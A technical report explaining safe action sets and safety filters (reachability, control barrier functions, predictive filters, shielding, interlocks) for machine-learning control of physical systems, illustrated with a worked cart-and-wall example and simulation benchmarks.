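# Safe action sets for machine-learning control of industrial and technical systems

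## What a safe action set is

In control engineering, a safe action set is the range of commands that a controller can give a machine at a particular moment without making a later accident or breach of an operating limit unavoidable. A controller reads sensors, works out a command, sends it to a motor, valve or brake, and repeats the cycle for as long as the machine runs. Engineers traditionally write the rule that turns readings into commands by hand. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes how machine learning has become a practical way to obtain that rule from data, but also how purely data-driven methods often struggle to meet strict safety requirements. One response is to restrict the learned rule to commands in a safe action set.

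The *state* of a machine is the measured quantities that describe it and its surroundings at one moment, such as a vehicle's position and speed or a cooling plant's temperatures and flows. An *action* is a command the controller can give, such as an acceleration, a valve position or a setpoint (a target value that a simpler, lower-level controller tries to reach). A *learned controller* is a rule, produced by machine learning, for choosing an action in each state. The learning method is often reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. A *constraint* is a condition that states or actions must meet, such as a maximum temperature.

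The *safe set* contains the states from which some sequence of actions keeps every constraint satisfied from then on. The *safe action set* contains the actions that, taken in the current state, leave the system in the safe set. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, put this formally. With Ω* for the largest safe set and s for the current state, their definition amounts to

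A_safe(s) = { a : every state that can follow s under action a lies in Ω* }

An action is not in the set if any disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a slipping wheel, could carry the machine outside Ω*, even if that disturbance is unlikely.

Some authors call a state safe if it meets the constraints at that instant. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the word this way and reserves "viable" for states and actions that also avoid failure over a future period. In this report, "safe" always includes avoiding failure over that period.

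### A cart and a wall

A cart is d metres from a wall and rolls towards it at v metres per second. Its controller picks an acceleration a, negative for braking, and holds it for one second before picking again. The brakes can decelerate the cart at up to b metres per second squared, and they hold it still once it has stopped. The only constraint is that the cart must not hit the wall.

During the second in which the command holds, the cart covers v + a/2 metres and ends at speed v + a. Full braking from that speed takes another (v + a)²/(2b) metres. The action is safe if both distances together fit into the space available:

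v + a/2 + (v + a)²/(2b) ≤ d

If d = 10, v = 4 and b = 2, and the motor can also accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the inequality becomes a² + 10a − 8 ≤ 0, which holds up to a = −5 + √33, or about +0.74. The safe action set runs from −2, the strongest braking available, to about +0.74 m/s², so the cart may brake, coast or speed up a little. At the upper limit, it covers 4.37 m in the first second, reaches 4.74 m/s and needs the remaining 5.63 m to stop.

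Now make the floor wet, so that the brakes manage only 1 m/s². The inequality becomes a² + 9a + 4 ≤ 0, and the upper limit drops to about −0.47. Nothing about the cart's position or speed has changed, yet coasting is no longer safe and the cart must brake at once. The same calculation at other distances, always at 4 m/s, gives these sets:

| Distance to wall | Dry floor (m/s²) | Wet floor (m/s²) |
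|---|---|---|
| 10 m | −2 to +0.74 | −1 to −0.47 |
| 8 m | −2 to 0 | −1 only |
| 7 m | −2 to −0.42 | empty |
| 4 m | −2 only | empty |

The cart is in the safe set when its stopping distance is no longer than the gap, that is, when v² ≤ 2bd. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, an aerospace engineering tutorial, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) derive v² ≤ 2d for a car driving at a wall with a maximum deceleration of one unit. This is the same condition as for the wet-floor cart.

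### What the set depends on

At 7 m on the wet floor, the cart still satisfies the constraint because it is touching nothing, but it needs 8 m to stop, so a collision is already certain. Hobbs and colleagues give the more extreme example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the difference between the constraint and the safe set to the limits of the actuators, because with unlimited brakes every position short of the wall would be safe. Similarly, a chemical reactor can be below its temperature limit but producing heat faster than its cooling can remove it. A controller that checks only whether the constraint holds now will detect the danger too late to prevent a violation. Its choice of action still matters then, since full braking from 7 m reduces the cart's speed at the wall from 4 m/s to 1.4 m/s.

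As the wet floor shows, the safe set depends on assumed grip as well as position and speed, and real grip varies a good deal. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions (226 to 237)*, official British advice to drivers, gives stopping distances as double or more in the wet and up to ten times longer on ice or snow. Halving the cart's braking doubles its stopping distance, which matches the minimum for wet weather; a tenfold increase would mean 40 m from 4 m/s. Grip also varies from one wet surface to another. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) gives typical friction coefficients of 0.7 to 0.9 for dry roads, 0.4 to 0.7 for wet and 0.2 to 0.4 for icy ones.

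*Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues, 2026) measures how a wrong assumption about friction affects the safety of a car cornering near the limit of its tyres. The system corrects steering and drive commands to keep the car between two track boundaries, and it takes the assumed friction coefficient as an input. In simulation, with 30 runs per setting, the car stayed within the boundaries on every run when the assumed coefficient was correct. When the true coefficient was 0.72 and the assumed one was 0.92, the car left the track in 73% of runs. When the assumed coefficient was 0.52 instead, it still left the track in 17% of runs.

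That last figure differs from the cart example, where underestimating the brakes only wastes time. Sahin and colleagues explain that commands suited to a slippery road can push a car out of its corridor when the tyres grip better than expected. A cautious estimate of one number is therefore not necessarily safe when a machine has to steer as well as stop. The team also drove a full-size car, which stayed within the boundaries throughout, but only on dry pavement and with assumed grip values fairly close to the true one.

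Conditions can also change within a single manoeuvre. In a highway simulation in *Policy Library CBF* (2026), the friction of a stretch of road is unknown until the vehicle enters it, and braking alone may then no longer be enough to avoid an obstacle. Similarly, the cart is allowed to coast when it is 8 m from the wall on a dry floor. One second later it is 4 m from the wall, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop under full braking. If those last 4 m are wet, it brakes fully but still hits the wall at 2.8 m/s.

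The inequality comes from physics, but people choose some of the numbers that go into it. The calculation above allows the cart to stop just touching the wall. An engineer who wants a metre to spare replaces d by d − 1, and at 10 m the upper limit falls from +0.74 to about +0.39 on the dry floor and from −0.47 to about −0.73 on the wet one. The braking figure is also a choice, since it might be measured on a new or worn cart, empty or loaded.

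Hobbs and colleagues describe how a time margin was set for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, which takes over and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and dive angles and pulled up when they felt they had to. Their behaviour and ratings led to the criterion that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a pull-up would still work. The margin reflects what pilots would tolerate as well as what the aircraft could do. Pilots can also select smaller buffers for low flying, or switch the system off.

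Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a "derived" safe action set, which follows from constraints on the state as the cart's does, from a "specified" one, which someone writes down as a list or range of permitted commands without calculating it from those constraints. A specified set takes little computation to use, but whether it keeps the machine in the safe set depends on the judgement of whoever wrote it.

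### Why a learned controller needs a verified set

A reinforcement-learning controller learns by exploring, which includes trying bad actions. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that an ordinary learner typically acts at random at first and repeats undesired actions many times before learning to avoid them. Penalising collisions in the reward makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out, because the penalty may not cover every case, or the trained controller may encounter a state unlike any in its training. Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantee for reinforcement learning that works without a model of the machine.

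One common approach, weaker than a guarantee, caps the expected total amount of constraint violation. Oh and colleagues object that a cap on an average still permits a rare catastrophe on a single run. Process plants typically require the constraints to hold at every time step, during training as well as in use, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025).

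For most machines, nobody knows the exact safe action set, so engineers can't simply give it to the learner. Two numbers describe the cart, and its set follows from a quadratic equation, but the largest safe set is difficult to compute for nonlinear systems with limited actuators. Engineers can instead build a check that takes a state and a proposed action and returns 1 if it can confirm that the action is safe and 0 otherwise. The actions that pass form the *verified safe action set*. Krasowski and colleagues require that the check never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones.

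Suppose the cart's speed sensor reads 4 m/s, with a possible error of 0.2 m/s either way. The check has to allow for 4.2 m/s, which lowers the upper limit on the dry floor at 10 m from +0.74 to about +0.51. If the true speed is 4 m/s, every command between those two values is safe, but the check still rejects it. Walter and colleagues describe the same problem more generally. A method that encloses all the states an action might lead to usually encloses too many, so the set of actions it permits is too small. Much of the research on computing these sets aims to reject fewer safe actions.

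In return, the designer gets a guarantee that a machine will always have a verified action available if it starts in a state that has one and takes only verified actions. Krasowski and colleagues prove this by induction, since a verified action leads only to states in which at least one further action is verified. For the cart, full braking is always available in the next second because the check on the previous command already allowed for it.

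The proof guarantees safety only if its model covers every behavior of the real machine and its surroundings that affects safety. If a check uses figures for a dry floor but the cart is on a wet one, the cart can hit the wall even though each step of the proof is valid. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that without an adequate model, this kind of guarantee is not available and only weaker methods remain.

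### Three layers of protection

A cart in a working warehouse would have more than one protection, so an accident-free record does not by itself show which one was responsible. The learned controller may never have proposed a dangerous command, or another protection may have caught every one it did propose. It therefore helps to distinguish the limits on the controller's commands, the safety filter or fallback controller, and the independent interlocks.

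Command limits restrict which commands the learned controller can issue. In *OperAItor* (2026), a language model operates a simulated chemical plant. It may change permitted targets and start equipment, but it cannot replace the ordinary controllers that hold those targets or override the protective shutdown logic. Such limits are easy to write and inspect, but a fixed numerical limit does not account for the system's state. For example, a cap of +0.5 m/s² on the cart's acceleration is harmless at 10 m on a dry floor but allows a collision at 7 m.

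A *safety filter* takes the state into account. It checks whether each proposed action is in the verified safe action set and changes any action that is not. Oh and colleagues describe an ideal filter that always outputs a safe action and never changes one that was already safe. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can change the learned controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, because the filter does not depend on how that controller works.

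A *fallback controller* is a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one is not allowed to act. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) pairs a learned controller that has no guarantee with an existing one that provably reaches its goal, though perhaps inefficiently, and decides at each step which of them acts. The F-16 system works the same way, except that a human takes the place of the learned controller. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn, and the system recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Sometimes the task itself has to end, for instance after a sensor fails. For such cases, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) places a separate fail-safe supervisor above the ordinary filters to bring the vehicle to a condition of minimal risk.

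An *interlock* is a separate protective device that stops or blocks equipment when a limit is crossed, whatever the controller commands. In its guidance on control systems, HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses the word more narrowly, for protection that prevents an operator or controller from taking a hazardous action. It uses "trip" for protection that detects that a limit has been passed and returns the plant to a safe state. Under the guidance, both should be sufficiently independent of the control system. Control Engineering's *Separating process control and safety systems* illustrates this with a tank. The control system fills the tank using one level sensor and one valve, and the overflow protection has its own level sensor, logic unit and valve.

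The cart's equivalent might be a switch on the floor one metre from the wall that cuts the motor and applies the brakes. It would stop a cart arriving at up to 2 m/s on a dry floor, or 1.4 m/s on a wet one, so somebody also has to choose its position. If the distance sensor sticks at 10 m, the learned controller and the safety filter both go wrong, but the switch still works because it has its own sensor. HSE's guidance also limits how far a designer may rely on the control system alone. Nobody may claim that the control system fails less often than once in 100,000 hours unless it is built and managed as a safety-related system.

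## Mathematical proofs: how safe action sets are computed

Control engineers use four main methods to compute verified safe action sets for machines more complicated than the cart: Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, control barrier functions, predictive safety filters and shielding. All four rely on the same short proof and differ mainly in how much of the work happens before the machine starts.

### Control invariance and the induction proof

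A set of states is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the machine in the set under every disturbance the model allows. If every state in the set also meets the constraints, a machine that starts there can stay safe indefinitely. The cart's standstill positions short of the wall form such a set, because a stopped cart with its brakes on does not move. The dry-floor states with v² ≤ 4d form a larger one, because full braking keeps the cart in it. No larger control invariant set avoids the wall, so this one is the safe set.

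Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter* that engineers can usually find a control invariant set easily, but struggle to find one big enough to be useful. For example, a robot that never moves avoids every collision but does no work. Some prototype automated cars took the exit ramp because they could not verify that merging into moderately busy traffic was safe.

The proof needs a control invariant set C whose states all meet the constraints, and a check that accepts an action only if every state that can follow it lies in C.

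1. The machine starts in C, so at least one action passes the check.
2. The filter lets through only actions that pass, so the next state is also in C.
3. At least one action passes from that state too, and the argument repeats at every later step.

These steps do not depend on how the controller picks its actions. Hsu and colleagues generalise the proof to any filter made of a monitor that checks actions, a fallback controller, and a rule for intervening. The monitor may accept an action only if the fallback could still keep the machine safe afterwards. The fallback must remain available, even if it never runs.

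The proof has two limits. Krasowski and colleagues note that if a run ends after a fixed number of steps, its last state must meet the constraints but doesn't need to have a verified action. A cart could therefore finish a verified run a metre from the wall at full speed, which is harmless in a simulation that then resets. The proof also covers only the moments when the check runs, so a robot arm could swing through an obstacle between checks. The cart avoids this problem because it only rolls towards the wall, so it is closest to it at the end of each second.

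### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set in advance by working backwards from failure. The engineer first chooses a margin g(s) that is positive where the constraint holds and negative where it fails. For the cart, g is the distance d. The computation then assigns each state a value, one step of look-ahead at a time:

V_k(s) = min { g(s), max over a of min over w of V_{k+1}(next state) }

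Here a is the action and w is the disturbance. The value of a state is the smallest margin the machine will have over the coming steps if the controller chooses as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. States with a value of at least zero are safe.

Take the cart at 4 m/s on the dry floor, with no disturbance. With no look-ahead, any distance above zero counts as safe. Looking one second ahead, even full braking covers 3 m, so the cart needs at least that much room. A second step adds the last metre before it stops, which makes 4 m, and further steps add nothing. Repeating this for every speed gives

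V = d − v²/4

which is the gap that remains once the cart has braked to a standstill.

In operation, the filter predicts the state that would follow the proposed command and looks up that state's value. If the value is at least zero, the filter passes the command. Otherwise it applies the action with the highest value, which for the cart is full braking. At 10 m and 4 m/s, commands from −2 to +0.74 pass, so the method recovers the whole safe action set.

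Hsu and colleagues warn that this kind of switching can make a machine jerk back and forth near the edge of the safe set. Suppose the cart's learned controller always outputs +2 m/s². The filter rejects the first output and brakes at −2 m/s², which leaves the cart 7 m from the wall at 2 m/s. From there +2 m/s² is just acceptable, so the cart accelerates as hard as it can, then has to brake fully for two seconds to stop exactly at the wall. Each applied acceleration was safe, but the ride would be uncomfortable.

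A larger problem is the amount of computation the table requires. A computer usually stores V on a grid, and *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (2015) states that the work grows in proportion to kⁿ for k grid points in each of n state variables. With 100 points per variable, the cart needs 10,000 grid cells, while a machine with six variables needs a trillion. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) puts the practical limit at five or six variables and reports that even small problems take seconds to minutes to compute. The method in the 2015 paper avoids this limit for systems that split into independent parts, since the work then depends on the largest part. Other researchers train neural networks to approximate V without a grid. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's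 Maximum Principle* (Dallas, Lew and colleagues, 2026) reports that a safety filter built this way ran in about 3 milliseconds for a racing car with eight state variables.

A table computed in advance is also valid only under the conditions it assumes. If the floor gets wet, every entry for a moving cart is wrong. Strictly speaking, a robot exploring an unknown building would need a new solution after each observation, so engineers mostly use grid-based reachability offline.

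### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. The engineer looks for a function h(s) that is at least zero on a control invariant set and negative outside it. The filter then accepts an action only if

h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ h(now), with γ between 0 and 1

This is the same as h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now). The margin h may shrink by at most a fraction γ in each step, so if it starts at or above zero, it never becomes negative.

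For the cart, h = d − v²/4 works. At 10 m and 4 m/s it equals 10 − 4 = 6. After one second at acceleration a, the distance is 6 − a/2 and the speed is 4 + a, so

h(next) = 6 − a/2 − (4 + a)²/4 = 2 − 2.5a − a²/4

With γ = 1, this only has to be at least 0. The condition becomes a² + 10a − 8 ≤ 0, the inequality found earlier, and the permitted range is −2 to +0.74. With γ = 0.5, it has to be at least 3, which gives a² + 10a + 4 ≤ 0 and a range of −2 to about −0.42. As γ approaches 0, the range shrinks to full braking, the only command that keeps h at 6. The brakes, the wall and the floor are the same in all three cases, so it is the engineer's choice of γ that rules out coasting (a = 0) in the last two.

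In return, the filter intervenes more smoothly. A barrier filter normally picks the permitted action closest to the one proposed. If the learned controller keeps proposing +2, the filter with γ = 1 allows +0.74 in the first second and then has to brake fully until the cart stops. With γ = 0.5, it commands −0.42, −1.02 and −1.23 in the first three seconds and never brakes fully. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same trade-off between gradual intervention that starts early and abrupt intervention near the boundary. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds this kind of condition to precomputed invariant sets, so that one number controls how forcefully the filter intervenes.

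In continuous time, for machines whose motion depends linearly on the command, the online calculation is a quadratic program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Finding h is harder. The function used for the cart is the value function V from the previous method, and Hsu and colleagues confirm that V is always a valid barrier function where it is smooth. But an engineer who can compute V already has the safe set. For more complicated machines, the available formulas often give only part of the safe set.

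Setting h = d, the constraint itself, does not work because the resulting set is not control invariant, so the third step of the proof does not hold. With γ = 1, the filter requires only that the cart not be past the wall one second later. At 10 m and 4 m/s it allows +2, which takes the cart to 5 m at 6 m/s. The filter then allows only full braking, which brings the cart to the wall at 4 m/s. After that, it allows no command. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) reports a similar failure in simulations of a ground robot, where one of the barrier methods compared had eight safety violations because its quadratic program had no solution.

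### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter requires only a small *terminal set* in which the machine can certainly remain safe, not a description of a large safe set. At every step, it searches for a plan that ends in the terminal set. Schoellig and colleagues write this search as an optimisation over a sequence of T actions. The first action must be as close as possible to the proposed one, every predicted state must meet the constraints, and the last state must lie in the terminal set. The filter applies the first action, then plans again from the new state.

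For the cart, the terminal set can be the standstill positions short of the wall. Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circular holding patterns for them. For spacecraft, they suggest orbits that stay clear of other objects.

The number of steps, T, affects which actions the filter accepts. From 4 m/s the cart needs two seconds of full braking to stop, so with T = 2 the filter accepts only −2. With T = 3 the cart can coast for one second before braking, but any acceleration would leave it still moving at the end of the plan, so the range is −2 to 0. With T = 4 or more, distance is the only limit and the range is −2 to +0.74. A larger terminal set can make up for a short plan. If that set also includes all states with at least 1 m to go and a speed of at most 2 m/s, from which the cart can always stop, the upper limit for T = 3 rises from 0 to +0.4.

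The induction step reuses the previous plan. Suppose the filter accepts +0.74 because the cart can follow it with three seconds of braking. One second later, those three seconds of braking are still a valid plan, and the filter can extend it by one step of standing still. The search therefore always has at least one solution. If the solver fails to find one in time, the filter can follow the rest of the old plan.

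A predictive safety filter shifts computation from design to operation, because it solves a planning problem in every control cycle. For linear systems with suitable constraints, this problem is a quadratic program. For nonlinear systems it is harder, and a solver may find only a local optimum. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) uses car racing as a test case because racing requires real-time control decisions at the vehicle's limits.

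### Shielding with a fixed backup

Simulation-based shielding replaces the search with a single test. The filter simulates the proposed action for one step, then a fixed backup controller from there. If the simulated machine reaches a terminal set without breaking a constraint, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over, which the previous check has already shown to work from the current state. The F-16 ground-collision system uses this approach, and its backup manoeuvre is a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up.

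The permitted set now depends on how good the backup is. If the cart's backup is full braking, the range at 10 m is again −2 to +0.74. If the cart carries glassware and the designer instead writes a backup that brakes at only 1 m/s², the upper limit drops to −0.47, even on a dry floor with good brakes. At 4 m/s the cart can stop in 4 m, but this backup needs 8 m, so the filter treats many safe states as dangerous.

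A good backup controller can still lead to needless interventions if the filter only evaluates switching to it immediately. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could hide. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The backup controller drove the robot to the pocket. Ten times a second, basic shielding checked whether the robot could continue for another tenth of a second and still get back to the pocket. It kept sending the robot back, and the robot never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, a variant that also checks later switching times, up to ten seconds ahead, the robot waited in the pocket while the obstacle passed once and then went on to the goal.

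Averaged over five trials, the ordinary controller was in control 87.5% of the time with gatekeeper, compared with 55.3% with basic shielding. With a third method, which builds barrier conditions from simulations of the backup, the figure was 28.8%, and the system did not reach the goal. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper accepts every state that basic shielding accepts, because switching to the backup immediately is one of the options it tests. Testing more options increased the time per decision from 1.3 to about 11 milliseconds, but running the simulations in parallel brought it back to 1.3.

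### What each method costs and recovers

| Method | Work before operation | Work at each step | Permitted range at 10 m, 4 m/s, dry floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Compute a value for every grid cell | Look up one value | −2 to +0.74 |
| Barrier function | Find a valid h | Solve a small optimisation | −2 to +0.74 (γ = 1); −2 to −0.42 (γ = 0.5) |
| Predictive filter | Find a small terminal set | Plan T steps | −2 to 0 (T = 3); −2 to +0.74 (T ≥ 4) |
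| Shielding | Write a backup and find a terminal set | Simulate the backup | −2 to +0.74 (full braking); −2 to −0.47 (gentle braking) |

All four can recover the cart's entire safe action set, but only because the cart is simple enough for the best backup to be obvious. Hobbs and colleagues found much the same when they compared four filters on a car accelerating towards a wall. The filters kept the car within nearly identical regions, though the two that used barrier conditions were slightly more cautious. In machines with many variables, grid-based reachability becomes impractical and the other methods usually recover less than the full set. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) describes one way to recover more of it. The method simulates a backup that aims for a small region covered by a barrier function, and so certifies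 a larger region around it.

The methods also differ in how easily they adapt to changing conditions. If the floor becomes wet, a person or sensor must first detect the change. The designer must then recompute a reachability table or barrier formula, unless one was prepared for wet floors. A predictive filter or shield only needs a new braking figure in its simulation, and the permitted set changes at the next step. Hobbs and colleagues count this as an advantage of methods that simulate online, but caution that predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

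### Bounded disturbances, probabilities and budgets

So far the cart has moved exactly as its equations predict. A *robust* guarantee allows for every disturbance within a stated bound. Suppose an uneven floor can add or subtract up to 0.2 m/s² from whatever the cart is doing. In the worst case the cart accelerates 0.2 harder than commanded and then brakes at only 1.8. The condition becomes

v + (a + 0.2)/2 + (v + a + 0.2)²/(2 × 1.8) ≤ d

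and the upper limit at 10 m and 4 m/s falls from +0.74 to +0.34. Reachability includes such disturbances through the "min over w" in its formula. Robust barrier functions require their condition to hold for every disturbance, and when the possible disturbances form a shape with flat sides, Hobbs and colleagues show that the filter only has to check the corners. Predictive filters and shields have to follow a spreading band of possible positions. For the cart it reaches 0.9 m either side of the prediction after three seconds.

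The guarantee is as strong as before, provided that the bound is true, but the set of safe actions is smaller. It can become too small around people, whose behaviour is hard to bound. A robot that has to assume everyone nearby will move in the most dangerous way possible may find no acceptable route and stop altogether.

A *probabilistic* guarantee accepts a small chance of failure, δ:

P(every constraint holds at every step) ≥ 1 − δ

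Some methods limit the chance of failure at each step rather than over the whole run, which is a much weaker guarantee. If a cart checks once a second and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in an hour is about 97%. A machine can also meet a probabilistic limit while failing every time a rare condition occurs. If 1% of the floor is wet, a filter could ignore wet patches and still be right 99% of the time. Hsu and colleagues consider probabilistic guarantees suitable for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional bump is tolerable, but see practical problems with them in automated driving.

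Engineers can raise the probability by shrinking the set. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, trained a neural network to approximate the safe set for three vehicles avoiding each other. They then simulated three million starting states to estimate how wrong the network could be, and raised the value a state needed to count as safe. In their tests, the share of cases wrongly judged safe fell from 0.8–2.2% to zero. The share wrongly judged unsafe rose from zero to 6.8–16%, and was highest at the most aggressive setting of γ.

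An *expected-cost budget* gives up more. In a constrained Markov decision process, a common formulation in reinforcement learning, the learner maximises its reward subject to

E[ Σ c(s_k, a_k) ] ≤ D

The function c gives the cost of a violation at step k, the sum covers all steps of a run, E is the average over all runs that could occur, and D is the budget. If c is 1 when the cart hits the wall and 0 otherwise, and each run ends at the first collision, a budget of 0.01 allows a collision in one run out of a hundred. If c is the speed of impact, hitting the wall at 4 m/s in 1% of runs gives the same average cost as hitting it at 0.4 m/s in 10% of runs, although the damage could be very different.

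Such a budget does not define a safe action set. Whether the cart may accelerate at 7 m depends on how much of the budget the controller uses in all its other runs, so a filter that uses only the current state cannot determine whether to allow it. Only a budget of zero would rule out violations, and even then, a learner that estimates the average by trial and error has to cause some violations to learn how much they add to it.

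*Soft constraints* also weaken the safety guarantee. They let the controller exceed a limit by an amount ε but add a penalty for doing so. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems, a large enough penalty ensures that the controller exceeds limits only when it cannot meet all the hard constraints. At 7 m on the wet floor, for example, no safe action exists. A filter with hard constraints finds no solution there, but one with soft constraints still brakes as hard as possible.

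### What the proofs assume

Each of these proofs starts from a list of constraints that somebody wrote. For the cart, the list contains only the wall. The proof doesn't protect a person standing between the cart and the wall until an engineer adds a constraint for people and a sensor that detects them. Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee rules out a specified class of failures under specified conditions, and that critics often mistake it for a promise of absolute safety.

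The filter also needs the system's current state as input. Most of the theory assumes perfect measurements, which Hsu and colleagues acknowledge is always a simplification. When measurements are imperfect, the filter has to check every state consistent with the sensor readings. For example, a robot in an unmapped building stays safe if it can always stop within the space it has already detected as free. If the cart's sensor has a range of only 8 m, the filter has to treat the limit of that range as the wall, and at 4 m/s the cart may coast but not accelerate. Old readings are also dangerous, because at 4 m/s a reading that is half a second old puts the cart 2 m further from the wall than it really is. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the requirements for a filter, along with corrective actions that the machine can carry out and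 a fallback for when the optimisation fails.

Actuators need enough authority to make the corrections that the proof relies on, and the model has to describe them correctly. If the filter's model uses a braking rate of 2 m/s² but worn pads provide only 1.5 m/s², the cart can hit the wall. At 10 m and 4 m/s, the filter accepts an acceleration of +0.74 m/s², as before. One second later, the cart is 5.63 m from the wall at 4.74 m/s, and the filter commands full braking, which according to the model will stop the cart just in time. After another second, the model predicts a speed of 2.74 m/s, but the cart is moving at 3.24 m/s with 1.63 m left. Even with perfect brakes, it would now need 2.63 m to stop, so it has left the safe set, which the model had ruled out. It hits the wall at about 2.4 m/s.

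With γ = 0.5, the same cart with worn brakes would have stopped in time, because the filter never requires more than 1.23 m/s² of braking in this run. This stop is lucky and not guaranteed by the calculation, since the engineer chose γ for smoothness and the calculation puts no bound on brake wear. On the wet floor, where the brakes can deliver only 1 m/s², the cart also hits the wall with this setting, at about 0.65 m/s.

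## Simulations and bench tests: confining a learner to a given set

A safety filter keeps a machine in its safe set whatever commands the learned controller outputs. The safety proofs do not establish how well a controller can learn its task while a filter keeps changing its commands. Researchers study this mostly in simulation, by fixing a safe set, training controllers with and without it, and comparing their rewards.

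Simulation is well suited to testing whether a filter keeps a learner within a given set, because a crash does no damage and an unprotected controller can serve as the comparison. It is poor evidence about the set itself, because the same equations usually produce both the safe set and the simulated machine. A run without violations therefore mainly confirms that the programmers built the filter correctly, not that the limits would be right for a real site.

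### Replacement, projection and masking

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of enforcing a verified safe action set. *Action replacement* replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, which either comes from a fallback controller or is drawn at random from the set. *Action projection* substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one. *Action masking* removes the unsafe actions before the controller chooses.

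Suppose the cart is at 10 m and 4 m/s on the dry floor, where the safe range is −2 to +0.74, and the learned controller proposes +1.5. With replacement, the fallback controller brakes at −2. Projection changes the command to +0.74. Masking prevents the learned controller from choosing +1.5 at all. If the controller picks from a short list, such as −2, −1, 0, +1 and +2, the mask removes +1 and +2 and scales up the probabilities of the others. For example, if the five commands had probabilities of 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30%, the remaining three would have probabilities of 25, 25 and 50%.

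Masking is harder when the commands form a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues propose compressing the full range onto the safe one. An output of +1.5 lies seven-eighths of the way from −2 to +2, so the cart would receive the command seven-eighths of the way from −2 to +0.74, which is +0.40. Their version also requires both ranges to have the same centre. For the cart, that would cut the permitted range to −0.74 to +0.74 and rule out hard braking. At 7 m, where the cart must brake at −0.42 or harder, no range centred on zero is safe.

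The table follows the cart for one second after an output of +1.5, ignoring the requirement of a common centre.

| Method | Command applied (m/s²) | State one second later | Safe range then (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement by full braking | −2 | 7.00 m, 2.00 m/s | −2 to +2 |
| Masking by compression | +0.40 | 5.80 m, 4.40 m/s | −2 to −1.48 |
| Projection | +0.74 | 5.63 m, 4.74 m/s | −2 only |

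Projection changes the command least but leaves the cart with only one safe command afterwards. Krasowski and colleagues found this in their experiments, where a few consecutive unsafe proposals quickly reduced the safe action set to almost nothing. Small rounding errors could then leave the projection without a solution, so the researchers had to reuse earlier solutions or keep a fallback controller ready.

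The methods also give the learner different experience. Early in training, a controller might propose accelerations evenly at random between −2 and +2, so about 31% of its proposals would be above +0.74. Projection changes all of these to +0.74, and replacement by full braking changes them to −2, so the learner sees one command far more often than any other. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range, which encourages exploration but makes it harder for the controller to exploit what it has already learned.

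Engineers must also choose what goes into the training data. If the controller proposed +1.5 but the cart braked at −2, they can record the outcome with the proposed action, with the executed action, or in two separate entries, one for each. They can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes a command.

### A benchmark on two balancing tasks

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods in simulations of a pendulum that has to stay upright and a quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that has to hover at a fixed point. The quadrotor moves only in a vertical plane, has six state variables and two commands, and receives random pushes of limited strength. For each task, they computed one control invariant set and used it with all three methods, so any difference in the results comes from how each method enforces the set. They trained controllers with four common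 reinforcement-learning algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and PPO, the last in both a continuous and a discrete version) and repeated each training run with ten random seeds.

The unprotected controllers violated the constraints during training and kept doing so after their performance levelled off. None of the three methods allowed a violation. This result is expected from the proof, because the simulated pushes stayed within the bounds the team used to compute the set.

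On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than projection or masking, and it changed fewer commands than projection. The team's intervention figures for masking are harder to compare because they measure the size of the safe action set rather than how often the filter acted.

The protected controllers performed better than the unprotected ones from the start, and their performance levelled off at least as quickly, so confinement did not slow learning. Krasowski and colleagues attribute these results partly to the smaller range of actions the protected controllers had to explore. They also note that an unprotected learner sometimes learns more about the machine by trying unsafe actions.

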